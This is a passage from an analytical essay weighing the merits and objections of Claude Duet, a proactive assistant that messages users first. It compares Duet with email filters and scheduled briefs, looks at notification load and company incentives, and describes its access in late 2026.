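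The philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in 2023 about a more ambitious version, an "Attention Guardian" that would protect people from unwanted demands on their attention. In a comment that *Claude Code #4* reproduces, Lazar says he now thinks such an agent is feasible. Duet does only part of this job, since it doesn't hold back other apps' notifications.

The second argument supports Duet less than it seems to. In the daily workflow, the author opens Claude and starts the brief, so the time saved comes from having one place to look, not from an assistant that writes first. Messaging first adds something only when the user wouldn't have asked in time. Its value depends on how often that happens, which nobody seems to have measured for small business owners.

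Nathan's complaint about agents that are waiting for decisions also supports a more modest case for assistants that message first. Someone who has given work to five agents has five more things to check, unless the agents report back. Even people who dislike unsolicited suggestions would probably want to know that a job they assigned is stuck.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that Duet adds notifications to phones that already have too many. Its approval requests interrupt people too. In Tech Brew's January review of Cowork, *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I'm finally at inbox zero* (2026), nearly every step triggered a permission request, which the reviewer found understandable but cumbersome. Duet should interrupt less, since it can read and draft without asking.

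Users may also be able to limit how often Duet messages them and on which topics. *Claude Duet feels more like a productized inbox than a real agent* (claudenews, 2026) mentions such controls, but this comes from a comment on press coverage, not from someone who had used the app, and Anthropic's release notes don't describe them. New users may want to look for these controls before turning off notifications altogether.

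In the same comment, claudenews argues that Duet will be either too timid, and miss things, or too noisy, and use up the allowance. This combines two choices. How readily Duet writes determines the balance between false alarms and misses, while how often it checks mostly determines the delay and how much of the allowance it uses. An agent that checks every four hours and reports everything it finds would send many messages but use fairly little of the allowance, while one that checks every 30 minutes would use a lot even if it almost never wrote. Anthropic could therefore make Duet write less readily without making it slower, though at any given level of accuracy it would then miss more.

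A second objection is that such tools take more time than they save. In Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot*, about the agent now called OpenClaw, a columnist admits to typically losing more time to productivity tools than they give back. Nathan's experience with Duet was better, but reviews from the first week are too early to show whether most people will save time overall. An owner who spends five hours connecting accounts, correcting memories and checking Duet's work, and then saves ten minutes a day, would recover those hours after 30 working days, or six weeks. That is about as long as the preview had been open in early December.

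The objection about priorities seems more serious. An owner who starts every day with Duet's brief sees the business in the order Duet has chosen, and may stop noticing what it leaves out. Supporters can reply that people also set priorities badly, as the daily workflow's author did, and that owners can still check the inbox. But an owner who reads the whole inbox every day saves very little time.

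Januschewsky (2026), in *Claude Duet: Neuer proaktiver Agent, nur für die USA*, would let an agent into an inbox only if it can't send anything the owner hasn't seen. That condition is sensible, but it has no effect on what the agent fails to mention. An occasional check would help more. An owner who reads everything one working day in five would find about a fifth of the misses, which should be enough to notice if Duet regularly overlooks the same client.

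Finally, the companies that sell these agents want people to use them more. Shao describes Anthropic as racing to secure a place in users' daily routines, and Huxiu's *Claude 终于忍不住抄作业了* (2026) describes the agents as competing to become the entry point to people's digital affairs. An assistant that messages first can remind people every morning that it exists, and it becomes harder to leave as its memory and channels fill up.

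In Anthropic's defence, it pays for the computing power each check uses, and subscribers pay nothing extra for Duet during the preview. A company that only wanted attention would probably check more often than every few hours, though the long interval could also be a way to limit costs. But Anthropic may still gain when Duet uses a lot of the allowance, because subscribers who run out can buy usage credits or a larger plan. Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, which gives it a more direct interest in what its agent suggests. Users would have more reason to trust either company's agent if it showed them how many of its messages they had ignored and offered to send fewer.

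### Schedules and rules that the user writes

Some people want an assistant that messages first but don't want it to decide what is important. Vonk is planning a replacement for Duet that uses scheduled tasks instead of Duet's checks, with Vonk writing the rule for what is worth a message. Nothing goes live without Vonk's consent. But the morning scan doesn't cover email or the calendar, and the main conversation works only while Vonk's computer is on.

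It also relies more on the model's judgment than it first appears to. The morning scan makes at most three suggestions, which limits the noise, but the model chooses them. To remove the model's judgment completely, the user has to name the sources or senders that count. *Claude Code #4* recommends a similar approach for news, using RSS feeds to collect new posts from websites the reader has picked.

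The café owner could have an ordinary email filter send an alert whenever one of the three finalists writes. Suppose the finalists send 12 emails during the week and only the one about Jenn's deadline needs the owner's attention. About 8% of the alerts are then useful, which is still above the 4% threshold from the earlier example. If the filter sends no alerts, the owner can tell that no finalist has written, whereas silence from Duet can also mean that it hasn't looked yet or has misjudged an email.

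The following table compares several arrangements, supposing that Jenn's email arrives at 10 a.m. and her other offer expires at 6 p.m.:

| Arrangement | What starts it | Who decides what matters | When the owner finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filter for the finalists | The email | The owner, in advance | At 10 a.m. |
| Brief on request each morning | The owner | The model | The next morning, unless the owner asks again |
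| Scheduled morning brief | A time the owner sets | The model, within the owner's instructions | The next morning |
| Search for finalists' emails every two hours | A schedule the owner sets | The owner, in advance | By noon |
| Duet, if it checks every four hours | A schedule Anthropic sets | The model | By 2 p.m., if Duet recognizes the urgency |

The filter works better here because the owner knew in advance that emails from finalists would matter. It would not help with the landlord's lease, where the urgency comes from a date in memory and a rule about the lawyer. It is also hard to write rules that connect facts from different places. In Anthropic's older briefing example, Claude reports that sales are moving through the pipeline 15% more slowly and links this to a message from a colleague, Maria, saying that two deals had slipped to the next quarter. A rule could report the 15% drop,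 but it could explain the drop only if its writer had anticipated Maria's message.

Owners could use both, writing filters for the few things they already know are urgent and leaving the rest to Duet, so that a mistake in its judgment would matter less.

### Access and features in early December 2026

Access seems to have changed little since the launch. The Ultra plan was added, but the waitlist was otherwise still limited to the individual US subscribers who could join in October. There are no signs of a wider release since the release notes of 25 November.

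Huxiu reports that Muse had about 10.2 million US downloads by 20 October, some 40 days after its launch. Downloads don't measure how many people kept using it, but the public should have much more experience with Muse than with Duet.

Vonk says the app has one tab for running jobs and another for finished work such as presentations and dashboards. Only the user can mark a task as done. Users can type or speak, though Nathan describes the voice feature as little more than dictation. They can't take over Duet's browser or choose its model, which is Opus 5.5 rather than Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have fixed some of the glitches that Nathan found in October without mentioning it in the release notes.
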